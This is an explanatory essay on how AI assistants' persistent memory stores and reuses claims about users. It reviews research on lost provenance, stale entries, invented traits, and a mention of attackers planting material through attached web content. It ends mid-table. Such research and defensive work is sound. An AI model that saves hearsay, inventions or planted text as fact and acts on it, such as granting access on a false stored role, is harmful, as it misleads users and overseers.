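# Trusting AI Memory: Why Assistants and Their Users Take Stored Records as True

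## How an AI assistant's memory works

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks when asked in ordinary language. The best known include ChatGPT (made by OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Copilot (Microsoft). Each runs on a large language model, which takes in text and generates text to follow it. At first, these assistants kept nothing from one conversation to the next, so users had to explain a diet or a project again each time. ChatGPT gained a memory feature in April 2024, according to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 account of the system. All four assistants now have one.

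Persistent memory is text that an assistant saves in one conversation and can read in later ones. A single saved item, such as "The user is vegetarian", is a memory entry. After saving an entry, the assistant tends to act on it as fact, and the person who supplied it tends to stop checking it. Either kind of trust can be misplaced without the other, but when both are, neither the assistant nor the user notices that the entry is false.

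### Memory, training and the current conversation

A language model's general knowledge is stored in its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Telling ChatGPT about a diet does not change the weights. OpenAI may later use that chat to train a model, but that is a separate process with its own setting. Its help page *Memory in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company may use personal accounts' chats and remembered information for training when "Improve the model for everyone" is on.

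The model also works from its context window, the text it reads before producing each answer. This normally holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and any documents the user has attached. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) calls this short-term memory because it lasts only as long as the session. A larger window improves recall within a session, but it is not persistent memory because nothing in it carries over to the next session automatically (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*).

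Persistent memory is stored outside the weights and the window, usually as plain text in a file or database. It can affect an answer only if the system copies it into the window. Dash and colleagues stress that a model processes everything in its window as one flat sequence, with no built-in division between instructions and data, and that it cannot reliably identify the source of a given passage. A developer can add a label such as "saved memories", but the model processes the label as part of the same sequence.

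### The four steps

A memory system writes, stores, retrieves and uses. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, a study of attacks on assistants' memory, give a compact notation for this. M is the store of entries. W is the writer, which produces new entries. R is the retriever, which picks entries out again, and G is the generator, the language model that composes the answer. The user's input U has two parts: q, what the user types, and d, any attached or linked material such as a web page. After the system processes U, the store becomes

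M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

that is, the old entries plus whatever the writer made out of the input. In a later session the user supplies a new input U′, and the answer y is

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The second equation does not include the original input U, so the generator receives only the new question and the retrieved entries. Anything the writer left out cannot inform the later answer unless the product can also search its old transcripts. In the first equation, U includes d, so words the user never wrote can be stored as an entry about the user, and attackers exploit this.

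Saving a memory usually involves consolidation, in which a model rewrites a conversation into short entries. For example, "I've been off meat since about January, mostly for my cholesterol" becomes "The user is vegetarian".

Real systems do more than add entries to the store, which is all the notation shows. Lin and colleagues list indexing, compressing, merging, gradual decay and eviction among the things that happen to entries after they are written. An entry can therefore change or disappear without the user saying anything new about the subject.

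Many systems retrieve entries by similarity of meaning. Software converts each entry into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the new question the same way and returns the entries with the closest lists. Other systems match keywords or follow links in a graph of people and things. Some don't select entries and instead put one standing summary into every conversation.

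In the last step, the generator uses the question and the retrieved entries to write an answer. If the assistant can send emails or run code, the entries can also shape those actions. Lin and colleagues add two phases to the cycle, one for sharing memories between agents or users and one for forgetting and rolling back. The four steps are enough to describe how one person's remark reappears in a later answer.

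### Who does the writing

Pulipaka and colleagues distinguish two designs. In a tool-based system, the model that talks to the user also writes the memories. It has a memory tool, a function it calls by producing a request in a set format that includes the text to save. Because the write happens during the conversation, the product can notify the user immediately.

In the other design, the conversing model only answers the user, and a separate memory manager then reads the exchange and extracts what to keep. Mem0, a memory system that developers can attach to their own assistants, works this way. The manager doesn't have to work quickly and can draw on many conversations. But it has only the transcript, and often no user is present when it runs, so it can't ask what an ambiguous remark meant.

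Pulipaka and colleagues put ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in the tool-based group, but that is now only partly right for ChatGPT. OpenAI describes its current system as a background process that synthesises memory from many chats, which is much closer to an external manager. Claude moved the other way in the same year, from a daily summary to saving memories during the chat. The two designs are best seen as ends of a range, and an update can move a product along it.

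### What an entry holds and what starts a write

Dash and colleagues sort the contents of long-term memory into three kinds. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as a preference, a company policy or a sister's allergy. Experience memory records what the assistant did before and how it turned out, such as that one file converter failed and another worked. Procedural memory holds steps that the assistant loads and follows when a matching task comes up. A false step in a procedure affects the assistant's behavior more directly than a false fact does, because the assistant carries out the step, while other information may outweigh the fact when the model reasons.

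They also identify four ways a write can begin. Each has a trigger and what they call a write authority, which determines what the entry contains.

| How the write begins | Trigger | What determines the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A request such as "remember that I prefer trains" | The request itself |
| Standing policy | Any incoming text that seems to fit a rule in the system prompt, such as "save relevant information" | The model's judgment that the text fits the rule |
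| Summarising a full context | The window reaches its limit, or the session ends | The summarising prompt and the model's summary |
| Turning a finished task into a procedure | A new workflow, a recovery from an error, a correction by the user, or a success | The model's judgment that the steps are reusable |

Only the explicit instruction is a direct write, in which the system stores what it received. In the other three, the model infers what to keep, and the rules that guide it can be very loose. Dash and colleagues examined OpenClaw, an agent system whose prompt told the model, in effect, to save what was relevant or important, without defining those words. They also found that systems typically save what the model selects without checking it first.

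The four differ in what triggers them, not in their subject matter. For example, a user who asks the assistant to turn the last hour's work into a reusable procedure is giving an explicit instruction, even though the result is procedural memory.

### The main products in late 2026

ChatGPT's original saved memories relied on strong cues, so a user had to say something like "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July" for the model to note it during the chat. In April 2025 OpenAI added the first version of a background process it calls dreaming, and in June 2026 it began to roll out a much stronger one. The new system also updates entries as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Some users can switch between this "improved" memory, which is a continually updated summary, and the older list of separate items. Depending on plan and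 region, ChatGPT can also draw on custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT looks for relevant context when that is likely to improve the response, so it does not go through all of these sources for every reply.

Claude now keeps a set of short topic files. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (2026), which announced the change, gives the example of a project deadline that moves to September. The user mentions the new date once, without asking Claude to remember it, and the next conversation starts from that date. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer tasks, uses the same files when it runs in the cloud. Some Enterprise customers still have the older arrangement, a single summary that the system refreshes every 24 hours and supplies to each new conversation outside a project. Paying users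 can also have Claude search their past chats. This search is separate from memory and appears on screen as a step, as Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* (2026) explains.

Google splits Gemini's memory into two parts. One holds instructions from users, which stay until they delete them. The other, a feature called Memory, is designed to infer what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (October 2026) calls "personalised insights" from past chats. Since November, some users have been able to read and edit these insights on a page that sorts them under headings such as relationships and work and keeps a history of changes. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reports that the page is officially for adult subscribers in the United States, but found it working on a free account elsewhere.

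Copilot combines saved memories with details it infers from chat history. A user can ask it to remember something, and a "Memory updated" notice confirms the save. Copilot can also offer to save what seems important. Microsoft writes that Copilot later merges related memories and updates outdated ones. The workplace version stores memories in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox. According to Topedia Blog's *Microsoft Copilot now uses work content for Enhanced Personalization* (2026), its personalisation now also learns from Teams chats, meeting transcripts and emails. Much of that text comes from colleagues, so an employee's profile can be based partly on other people's words.

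The products differ most in what happens when a user deletes a chat. In Gemini, deleting the chat stops personalisation based on it. In ChatGPT, a separate saved memory can remain after the chat that produced it is deleted. Claude's new topic entries also remain, although its older summary dropped material from deleted conversations. Microsoft says Copilot keeps saved memories but removes inferred details within seven days once the user has deleted every chat that mentioned them. So in three of the four products, an entry can remain after the only record of what the user said is gone. Logs don't always replace that record, since Microsoft's audit tool for workplace administrators records no memory actions and Anthropic does not log individual members' edits.

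### One remark, from conversation to answer

Suppose that in March a user is chatting with an assistant about a family illness and types, "my sister thinks she may be allergic to penicillin." The user is reporting the sister's belief, and the words "thinks" and "may" indicate that she is unsure of it. The date of the conversation shows when the user reported it. The user doesn't mention a doctor or a test.

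The most information is probably lost when the entry is written. If the user had said "remember this", the assistant might have stored the sentence nearly word for word. Under a standing policy or an end-of-session summary, the model writes its own entry, and the natural short version is "The user's sister is allergic to penicillin." This drops both hedges and any sign that the user was passing on someone else's guess. Lin and colleagues describe this hazard, in which a properly authorised summariser turns a tentative claim into an apparent fact, and it has been observed in experiments. The date is kept only if the system attaches one. A careful entry could read, "In March 2026 the user reported that the sister suspects a penicillin allergy; no test mentioned." That is more than twice as long, and a system built to keep entries short will tend not to produce it.

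Some products might not save the remark at all. Claude leaves health and other sensitive topics out of memory by default, so it should save the remark only if the user has switched on sensitive topics, and it should then show a notice at each save. Google, by contrast, states that Gemini may use sensitive information from chats when Memory is on.

The memory system may later merge the entry with others. If the user mentions that a sister called Anna is visiting in June, the merged entry might read "Sister Anna: visiting June, penicillin allergy", with June as the only date. A worse merge could file "penicillin allergy" under the household's medical needs, with no mention of the sister. An entry can also become outdated. If a test in April rules out Anna's allergy and the user never tells the assistant, the entry stays the same.

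In October the user asks which antibiotics a doctor might give Anna for an ear infection. The retriever returns the allergy entry because it is close in meaning to the question, but it does not return the March conversation. Retrieval can cause errors even when the stored entries are correct. The database may hold a date for the entry while the system copies only the text into the context window. Or the store may contain a second entry, "Anna's skin test in April came back clear", which ranks too low to be retrieved because it doesn't mention penicillin.

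The generator now has a question about antibiotics and an unqualified statement about an allergy in its context window. Its reply begins, "Since your sister is allergic to penicillin," which accurately reflects that text. A search of the old transcript could still recover the words "thinks" and "may", but nothing in the entry indicates that one is needed. Even if the entry had kept the hedge, the generator could have dropped it when phrasing the reply. If the memory manager processes whole exchanges, including the assistant's replies, it can then save the allergy a second time, with an October date, from a conversation in which nobody expressed any doubt.

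## What it means to treat a stored memory as true

In the penicillin example, the assistant repeated its entry accurately but still misled the user. An entry can be right in one respect and wrong in another, so "treating memory as true" needs a more precise definition before anyone can test for it.

### Four properties of an entry

An entry is faithful if it matches what its source said, including any doubts the source expressed. It is true if the claim matched the world when the source made it, and current if the claim still holds when the assistant uses it. It is authoritative if the assistant is entitled to let it direct its next action. An entry can have some of these properties and lack others.

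| Entry | What happened | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The user's train leaves at 9:40" | The user misread the ticket and typed 9:40 | Faithfulness | Truth |
| "The user's blood type is O" | The user said "probably O", and it is O | Truth, currency | Faithfulness |
| "The user has a hotel booked for 3 May" | The user later cancelled | Faithfulness, truth when stored | Currency |
| "Thursday at 3pm is free" | A calendar tool reported the gap correctly | Faithfulness, truth, currency | Authority to book a meeting |

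The hotel entry follows an example in *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for deciding which stored statements still apply. A genuine booking confirmation can still be traced to its source after the customer has cancelled. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the calendar example to show that a record's authority depends on what it is used for. A free slot is reason enough to suggest a meeting, but it doesn't show that the user wants one.

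A system treats memory as objective truth when it infers all four properties from the entry's presence in the store. With M as the store and e as an entry, it behaves as if

e ∈ M ⇒ e is faithful, true, current and authoritative

"Infers" here describes behaviour and does not imply that a model holds beliefs. The definition applies to the whole system because a model that receives only a bare sentence has no other information to use, however capable it is.

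He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, state formally why the inference fails. In their notation, slightly simplified:

admitted(e) ⇏ true(e)

authenticated(e) ⇏ true(e)

supported(e) ⇏ true(e)

not supported(e) ⇏ not true(e)

An admitted entry is one that the system has accepted into its store. Authentication confirms who wrote an entry, but an honest, identified person can still be mistaken. A supported entry satisfies the system's rules about evidence, but those rules can let a false claim through. A system designed to discard every unsupported entry would also lose many true ones. An entry's effect on a decision is not evidence that the entry is true. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a false memory can cause an action while supporting nothing.

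### The argument for vulnerability

The case that such systems are vulnerable has four premises:

1. Entries come from sources of mixed reliability.
2. Storage drops the source of a claim and any doubt about it.
3. The model acts on what remains as settled.
4. Nothing checks the entry when the model uses it.

If all four premises hold, whatever writes to the store steers later decisions. The writer could be an attacker, a user with a wrong idea, or a summariser that shortened a sentence too far. Each premise describes a tendency, and a bad entry does harm only if it gets through every stage, so the strength of the conclusion depends on how often each stage fails.

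Stored memories come from varied sources. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists an agent's own observations, messages from other agents, and outside sources of varying reliability. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as answering.) A store that holds only what one user typed is more uniform, but it still mixes what the user knows with guesses and hearsay.

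### What storage removes

Ordinary software can lose provenance even when no language model misreads anything. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a case in altk-evolve, a memory product. When its consolidation step merged several entries, it rebuilt the accompanying data from a fixed list of fields and silently discarded everything else, including a count of how much support each lesson had and a tag that another team relied on. The developers have since added a test that compares total support before and after each merge.

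Language models also lose this information when they rewrite text. Zhan and colleagues built a benchmark of 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim and lead to the same later task, but in one the user states the claim directly, while in the other it comes only from a source that cannot authorise its use, such as a third party's report or a suggestion by the assistant. They combined seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory systems.

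In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one claim came out of storage with more authority than its source had. The remaining combination avoided this only because it stored none of the unauthorised claims. On average, models left out 74% of the unauthorised claims, stored 8.2% with their limits intact, and stored 17.8% in a form that hid those limits. About two-thirds of the unauthorised claims that were stored therefore no longer showed their limits.

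Consolidation often loses the source of a claim, but instructions can make this much less common. When Zhan and colleagues required the models to keep the claim, 55.8% of the unauthorised claims gained authority. When they also told the models to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement, the share fell to 9.9%, and the models stored almost as many claims.

### The access-control experiments

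In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested what a model does with a stored claim when the evidence behind it is gone. Each model played an access-control agent. Its instructions ranked four roles (viewer, editor, admin, owner) and told it to grant a request if the person's role was high enough, deny it if not, and escalate if it could not reliably determine the role. In the main tests, a person called Alice was a viewer but the memory listed her as an admin, so granting her anything above viewer level was an error.

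Kwon first put different wordings of the false claim directly into the prompt, without the memory system. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model wrongly granted.

| Wording of the false claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| The same, attributed to a user | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
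| The same, with a forged "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "Probably an admin" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "A user thinks" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 81% recurs because of the test's design. Every model granted whatever an admin could have and refused only owner-level requests, so the mix of requests determined the figure. The differences between rows are more informative. Naming a user as the source made a substantial difference only to Haiku, and a forged official source made none, but adding a hedge often stopped the grants completely.

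Some hedges worked much better than others. In a further test, "reportedly an admin" led to as many wrong grants of access as the unhedged claim on four models, and nearly as many on Llama. Kwon also read the explanations that three models gave for granting access on "reportedly". GPT-4o mini and Llama never treated the word as a sign of doubt, and reasoned as if Alice were an admin. Sonnet raised the doubt in 18 of its 19 explanations but granted access anyway.

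To test whether the models simply lean towards granting access, Kwon reversed the error, making Alice a real admin who was listed in memory as a viewer. All three models in this test denied her every request they should have granted. When the memory was hedged, Sonnet and Llama stopped doing so, but GPT-4o mini still refused. The pattern also appeared in a budget-approval task, where flat, attributed and forged figures produced identical errors on all five models. Hedges helped less there, and "probably" barely changed Sonnet's decisions.

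#### What memory products did to the claim

Kwon then passed a short remark about Alice's promotion through two products that consolidate conversations, mem0 and LangMem, and through a control that stored each message word for word. Both products turned the remark into a standalone fact in all ten trials, while the control never did. Changing the model that mem0 used to extract facts made little difference. Each of four models stored at least four of five test sentences as confident assertions.

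Kwon describes this as turning hedged hearsay into fact, but the five test sentences are casual assertions with no "probably" or "I think", such as "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday." In these trials the products mainly removed the speaker and the setting. A small test of Zep, a memory service that tracks changes over time, gives better evidence that memory products remove doubt. Zep turned 11 of 12 rumours and all 12 attributed claims into plain facts, but it created no such fact from "probably an admin".

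When the memory store kept the original words but included no further warning, Sonnet escalated, but the other four models still granted everything the false role allowed. Instructing the model to preserve hedges during extraction worked better, cutting wrong grants on hedged hearsay from 45% to 10% while leaving confident statements usable.

#### The stale role

An outdated memory can lead an agent to grant access wrongly even without an attacker. In another test, conversations mentioned early on that Alice was an admin and then moved to other subjects. Her role later changed to viewer. When the same conversation included the change, both mem0 and LangMem updated the memory, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When it didn't, both products still listed Alice as an admin in all four conversations, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

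The entry here was faithful and had once been true, but it was out of date. Kwon writes that it carried no trace of its age, which is not quite right, because the mem0 example includes an approximate date for the promotion. LangMem's example is worse because it keeps the phrase "last week", which becomes false as time passes.

#### Three possible remedies

Labeling the entries from mem0 "unverified" reduced wrong grants from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. In a separate test without a memory product, the label reduced Sonnet's wrong grants from 77% to 18% but had no effect on GPT-4o mini's or Qwen's. So the paper's summary that models ignore the label is too strong. The label also led Haiku to escalate 74% of the decisions it should have made itself when the memory was correct.

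A direct instruction not to trust the entry eliminated wrong grants, but every model escalated every request even when the memory was correct. This is unsurprising, since the instruction prevented wrong grants by telling the agent to escalate any decision that depended on the entry instead of making it.

As a third remedy, Kwon gave three of the models an official directory that listed Alice's real role and told them to check the memory against it. They then decided every request correctly, with no escalations. The directory was always right, so this doesn't show what would happen if it were also out of date.

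The second source also has to be independent. Two entries that come from the same remark look like agreement, but the second adds no evidence. He and Yu trace each entry back to its original sources and count two entries as independent only if each has at least one recognised source and they share none.

#### Limits of the experiments

Kwon built the scenarios by hand to isolate a mechanism, and they don't show how often it causes errors in real use. Kwon also counts a grant based on a flat entry as an error, but a company might reasonably let an agent act on stored roles, which would make that grant correct. Three of the five main models date from 2024. Kwon used two newer ones, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, only in the tests of wording, where GPT-5.4 wrongly granted 5% of requests on hearsay and the mini version 41%.

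### Can models tell where text came from?

Newer models respond strongly to some labels. Zhan and colleagues gave seven models a stored claim and a task that required it. When the entry contained only the claim, the models took the action in 50.3% of cases where the claim's source did not permit it, and completed the task in 49.4% of cases where the source did. The source made almost no difference because the entry no longer showed it. Describing the source in the text of the entry lowered the rate of unauthorised actions to 40.5%. An explicit authority label lowered it to 5.8%, and the models still completed 53.9% of the authorised tasks.

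This seems to conflict with the weak effect of Kwon's "unverified" label. A likely explanation is that "unverified" describes an entry's history, so the model has to infer what follows from it, whereas Zhan and colleagues define their labels by what an entry may authorise. GPT-5.4 mini still took 33.1% of the unauthorised actions with a label attached to the bare claim.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, which tested mostly older open models on 450 tasks. They kept each statement the same and changed only whether its source was marked as trusted. When the statement contradicted the correct action, changing the marker changed the model's action in 5.4% of cases. Untrusted statements still influenced some of the models' actions.

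Without a label, a model has to judge where a piece of information came from. Psychologists call this source monitoring in people, and researchers have begun to test it in language models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews three earlier studies of whether models recognise their own writing. One found some ability, one found no consistent ability, and one found mixed results across models.

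*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a test from human psychology for six open models. In each trial, the model either copied the second word of a pair or made one up. It then had to say whether it had been given the word or had made it up, and how confident it was.

When asked immediately, every model identified all of its own words. The researchers then had the models work through a block of pairs before asking any questions. Without feedback, accuracy fell to 38% for the models' own words, compared with 76% for supplied words. Most models could barely tell the two apart and tended to answer "external", which inflated the 76% figure. Llama 3.3 70B was the clear exception. This bias matters for memory because a model that mistakes its own guess for something the user said could save it as a fact about the user.

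After the delay, the models' confidence was almost unrelated to whether their answers were right. Telling the models which answers were right made the two accuracy figures nearly equal, at about 57%, but it caused one small model to reverse its answers. Ranjan and colleagues tested older open models on simple word pairs, so the percentages may not apply to current assistants. But they left the whole conversation in the context window, which makes the task easier than judging an isolated entry months later.

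A test of newer models also found large differences between them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same text in a conversation as the model's own message, as the user's message or as a system message. Of 25 open models, seven recognised the message as theirs when it appeared in their turn. Six more represented it differently inside the network but didn't use the difference when asked who wrote it. The other twelve did neither. When the researchers edited the internal signal in six of the seven models that had recognised the message, those models stopped recognising it.

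That test depends on the marker showing whose turn a message belongs to, and consolidation normally removes it. A user's statement and an assistant's guess can then appear in the same list of memories. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) proposes keeping a link from each generated claim to the passage behind it. Keeping the markers would not fully solve the problem, because Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify the speaker largely by how the text sounds, even when its label differs.

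### Does anything check the entry?

Retrieval does not check whether an entry is true. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that the similarity between a question and an entry is a guide to the entry's relevance, but not to its truth or age. The remaining way to check the entry is for the model to look up the original record before acting.

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with sixteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. In the main scenario, an agent inherited six short memories about a struggling business and could open the records behind two of them. One memory prohibited a certain discount because an earlier trial had gone badly. A later record had lifted the ban, but the memory still included it.

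In the first run, the agents opened the relevant record in only 20% of cases. When the researcher removed the prohibition from the memory, they opened it in 67%. Where the prohibition was out of date, they followed it in 77% of decisions. When the experiment used one of the same models' two checks on the right record, their decisions agreed with the current record in 145 of 150 cases, up from 34. The agents could use a correction once they saw it, but they rarely looked for it.

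Agents opened the relevant record in 5% of cases when they had one check and in 89% when they had four. In a related scenario, adding a one-sentence instruction to prefer memories that state a limit raised correct decisions from 16 of 150 to all 150. Nakayashiki tested only small, scripted stores, where the outdated limit happened to be the one that mattered. Still, the results show that "nothing checks" is too strong, and it would be more accurate to say that agents with few checks tend to use them elsewhere.

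Checking a memory also requires something to check it against. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026), a companion paper, had models commit to a wrong result, such as a shopping total, and then carried forward either the total or the list of items. A later message named the mistake without giving the answer. A model could recalculate from the items but not from the total alone. Given only the total, four of eight models repeated the wrong figure, even though they declined to answer when the memory was empty. The OpenAI and Anthropic models declined both when they had only the total and when the memory was empty. But when the software required them to fill in a field, those models entered the old figure in at least 72% of cases, and never did so with an empty memory.

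Zhan and colleagues also tested the whole sequence, from conversation to action, with one pair of models. Of 350 unauthorised claims, 139 were stored and 59 led to a prohibited action (17% of all the claims and 42% of those stored). Automatically generated authority labels reduced the number of prohibited actions to zero and had almost no effect on authorised tasks.

### Two objections

Any useful assistant must trust some of its memory. An assistant that asked for proof every time it recalled a food preference would be worse than one with no memory. The experiments support this, since telling Kwon's agents to distrust memory made them useless even when the entry was correct. The experiments don't measure what share of entries are false in ordinary use. If that share is small and the decision is minor, acting on an entry without checking it is reasonable.

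This objection justifies acting on memory in many cases, but not inferring all four properties just because a record is stored. An assistant can reasonably suggest a restaurant based on a stored preference, but it needs more than a stored role to open a confidential file. It becomes vulnerable when it gives both entries the same weight.

The other objection, that stronger models will notice the problem, is only partly supported. GPT-5.4 gave hearsay much less weight than the smaller models did, and most of the newer models followed authority labels almost perfectly. But general ability is an unreliable guide. Among the open models for which developers had published results, Li and colleagues found almost no relation between recognising one's own messages and scores on a graduate-level science test. In Nakayashiki's main scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 failed to open the relevant record in 24% of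 cases in one run and 64% in a later one.

Reasoning alone also cannot recover a distinction that the store has lost, however good the answering model is. Suppose that two conversations, one containing a confirmed fact and the other a rumour, leave identical entries in the store. The answering model then receives the same text for both and has no basis for answering differently. A more capable one could consult another source or treat every such entry with caution. A more capable model writing the entries could keep the two conversations distinct in the store. However, in tests by Zhan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had the lowest average rate of false authority as a writer mainly because it stored few of the unauthorised claims at all.

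## How stored memories go wrong without an attacker

Stored memories can mislead even when nobody is trying to deceive the assistant. Rewriting can change what an entry means (distortion), and a model can add a trait that the user never mentioned (invention). Both produce unfaithful entries. An entry can also stop being current because the world has changed since it was written (staleness). Finally, an assistant can let an entry shape its answer to an unrelated question (misapplication). The entry may be faithful, true and current, but it has no authority over that question.

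Here is a test case for each. The distortion case comes from *MemFail* (2026), a set of stress tests for memory systems.

| Failure | What happened | Test question | Failing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Amara writes to her old teacher "only when she is physically in her hometown"; the entry has "only during certain visits to places" | Would she write from a distant beach resort? | "Maybe" |
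| Staleness | The entry has the user living in Boston; the user later mentions registering with a doctor "here in Denver" | Which gyms are near my home? | A list of Boston gyms |
| Invention | The user has mentioned only a nursing job and a cat; the entry adds "lives alone" | What do you know about my home life? | "You live alone" |
| Misapplication | The entry correctly records that the user fears failing at work | Why does my knee hurt when I run? | Work stress |

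*MemFail* classifies Amara's case as a retrieval failure because the hometown condition was still recoverable from the rest of the store. But the condition was already missing from the entry that reached the model. *STALE* (2026) tests cases like the Denver one, in which a new remark makes an old entry obsolete without referring to it.

### What ChatGPT stored about 80 people

The best evidence from a real product comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany. It recruited regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. European data protection law lets people obtain a copy of the data a company holds about them. Participants used this right to request their chat histories from OpenAI, which they then donated to the study. Each had at least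 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Of the 80 participants, 65 had memory entries, 2,050 in all.

To find out whether the user or ChatGPT had started each save, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory". They found one in 84 cases (4%), so ChatGPT saved the other 96% without a detected request. OpenAI's policy allowed this for details that might be useful later. The search probably missed some requests, since the phrases the paper lists are all English and 48 of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. But it would have had to miss a great many to change the finding that ChatGPT started most saves itself.

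The paper's abstract also reports that 84% of the memories are "directly grounded in user context", but this figure is the average share of a memory's words that appear somewhere in the user's history, not the share of memories that are grounded. The average was 63% when memories were compared with the user's messages in the whole conversation, and 47% when they were compared with the latest message alone. Common words will match by chance in a long history, and a memory can reuse a user's words while changing their meaning.

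In a separate, more informative check, the researchers had GPT-4o rate how well each entry followed from the user's full history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. On a sample of 50, its ratings agreed with the researchers' about 94% of the time. One participant asked for cheap meals that would give more energy, and ChatGPT stored that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet, which is a fair inference. Another typed "Give me bands like Nirvana" and got the entry "User likes Nirvana", which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported. Some low ratings were probably unfair, because ChatGPT had taken the information from an uploaded file that GPT-4o could not see.

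A "grounded" entry here is faithful to its source but may still be false. The researchers had people's chats but no independent record of their lives, so an entry that repeats a user's mistake, such as the misread train time, gets the top rating. "User likes Nirvana" is poorly grounded but quite likely true. About half of the entries (52%) described what users wanted, felt, believed or knew, which an outsider can hardly check. The history used for the 84% figure also includes earlier memories, so an error that ChatGPT stored in March would count as grounding for the same error in June.

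These entries come from ChatGPT's older list of saved memories. The newer background process rewrites far more, so its error rates could be quite different.

### Traits the user never mentioned

Models invent much more when they write about a user than the ChatGPT entries would suggest. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, built a test called MirageBench from 150 fictional people. Each has 15 attributes, such as an occupation, hobbies and a living situation, but the model learns only three facts. It then does six tasks for that person, including choosing a birthday gift, writing a dating profile and describing their apartment. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorts every claim about the person into one of four classes:

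- grounded, if it restates what the person revealed
- reasonable, if it takes one common-sense step beyond that
- stereotype, if it relies on what people of that job or group are supposedly like
- fabricated, if nothing supports it

The over-inference rate is the share of claims in the last two classes. It averaged 41.6% across 12 models and 143,616 claims, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B. A human annotator rated 400 of the claims and agreed with Claude 95% of the time about whether a claim was an over-inference.

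The tasks explain much of this. The over-inference rate was 27% for the gift task, where a model can choose a gift based on a stated hobby, and 58% for the apartment task, where it can only make the apartment up. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to list what they could infer, Claude judged only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. So the models can usually stay close to the evidence, but they don't when a task calls for details they lack.

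MirageBench scores claims in answers, not stored entries, so its 42% is not comparable with the 9% of ChatGPT memories that GPT-4o rated as weak or unsupported. But a system might save an invented detail from an answer to memory. A small pilot tested storage directly, with two fictional people and eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profile grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125, while GPT-5.4 nano's stayed at about 15. Instructions to keep earlier attributes encouraged growth, but GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the person described their first visit to a big city for fun.

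### What repeated rewriting does

Most memory systems also rewrite their own entries, and each rewrite can change the meaning a little more. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, checked 400 entries that models had written from benchmark conversations. Of the 391 they could judge, 78 (20%) contained something that the earlier conversation did not support. In one case, Sharon Brown "aspires to" establish a sports academy, but the stored version had her "actively building" it with the support of her social network. The conversation described her friends as supportive, but not of the academy.

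They then followed entries through four rounds of rewriting by two models. The share of entries in which a plan or possibility had changed status, for example from intended to done, rose from 16% to 78% with one model and from 12% to 93% with the other. Errors about timing rose almost as steeply. The sets of entries and the writing conditions also changed between rounds, so repetition may not account for the whole rise.

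Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, isolated the effect of repeatedly updating a model's memory. From ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids, they picked 19 that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions to those puzzles, updating its memory after each one. After ten rounds it solved only about 54% of them. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions in a single update, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the memory. The solutions were the same in both conditions, so the decline came from how the model updated its memory.

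The pattern also appeared when capable agents could inspect, revise or delete anything in their memory. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Model | No memory | Best result with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
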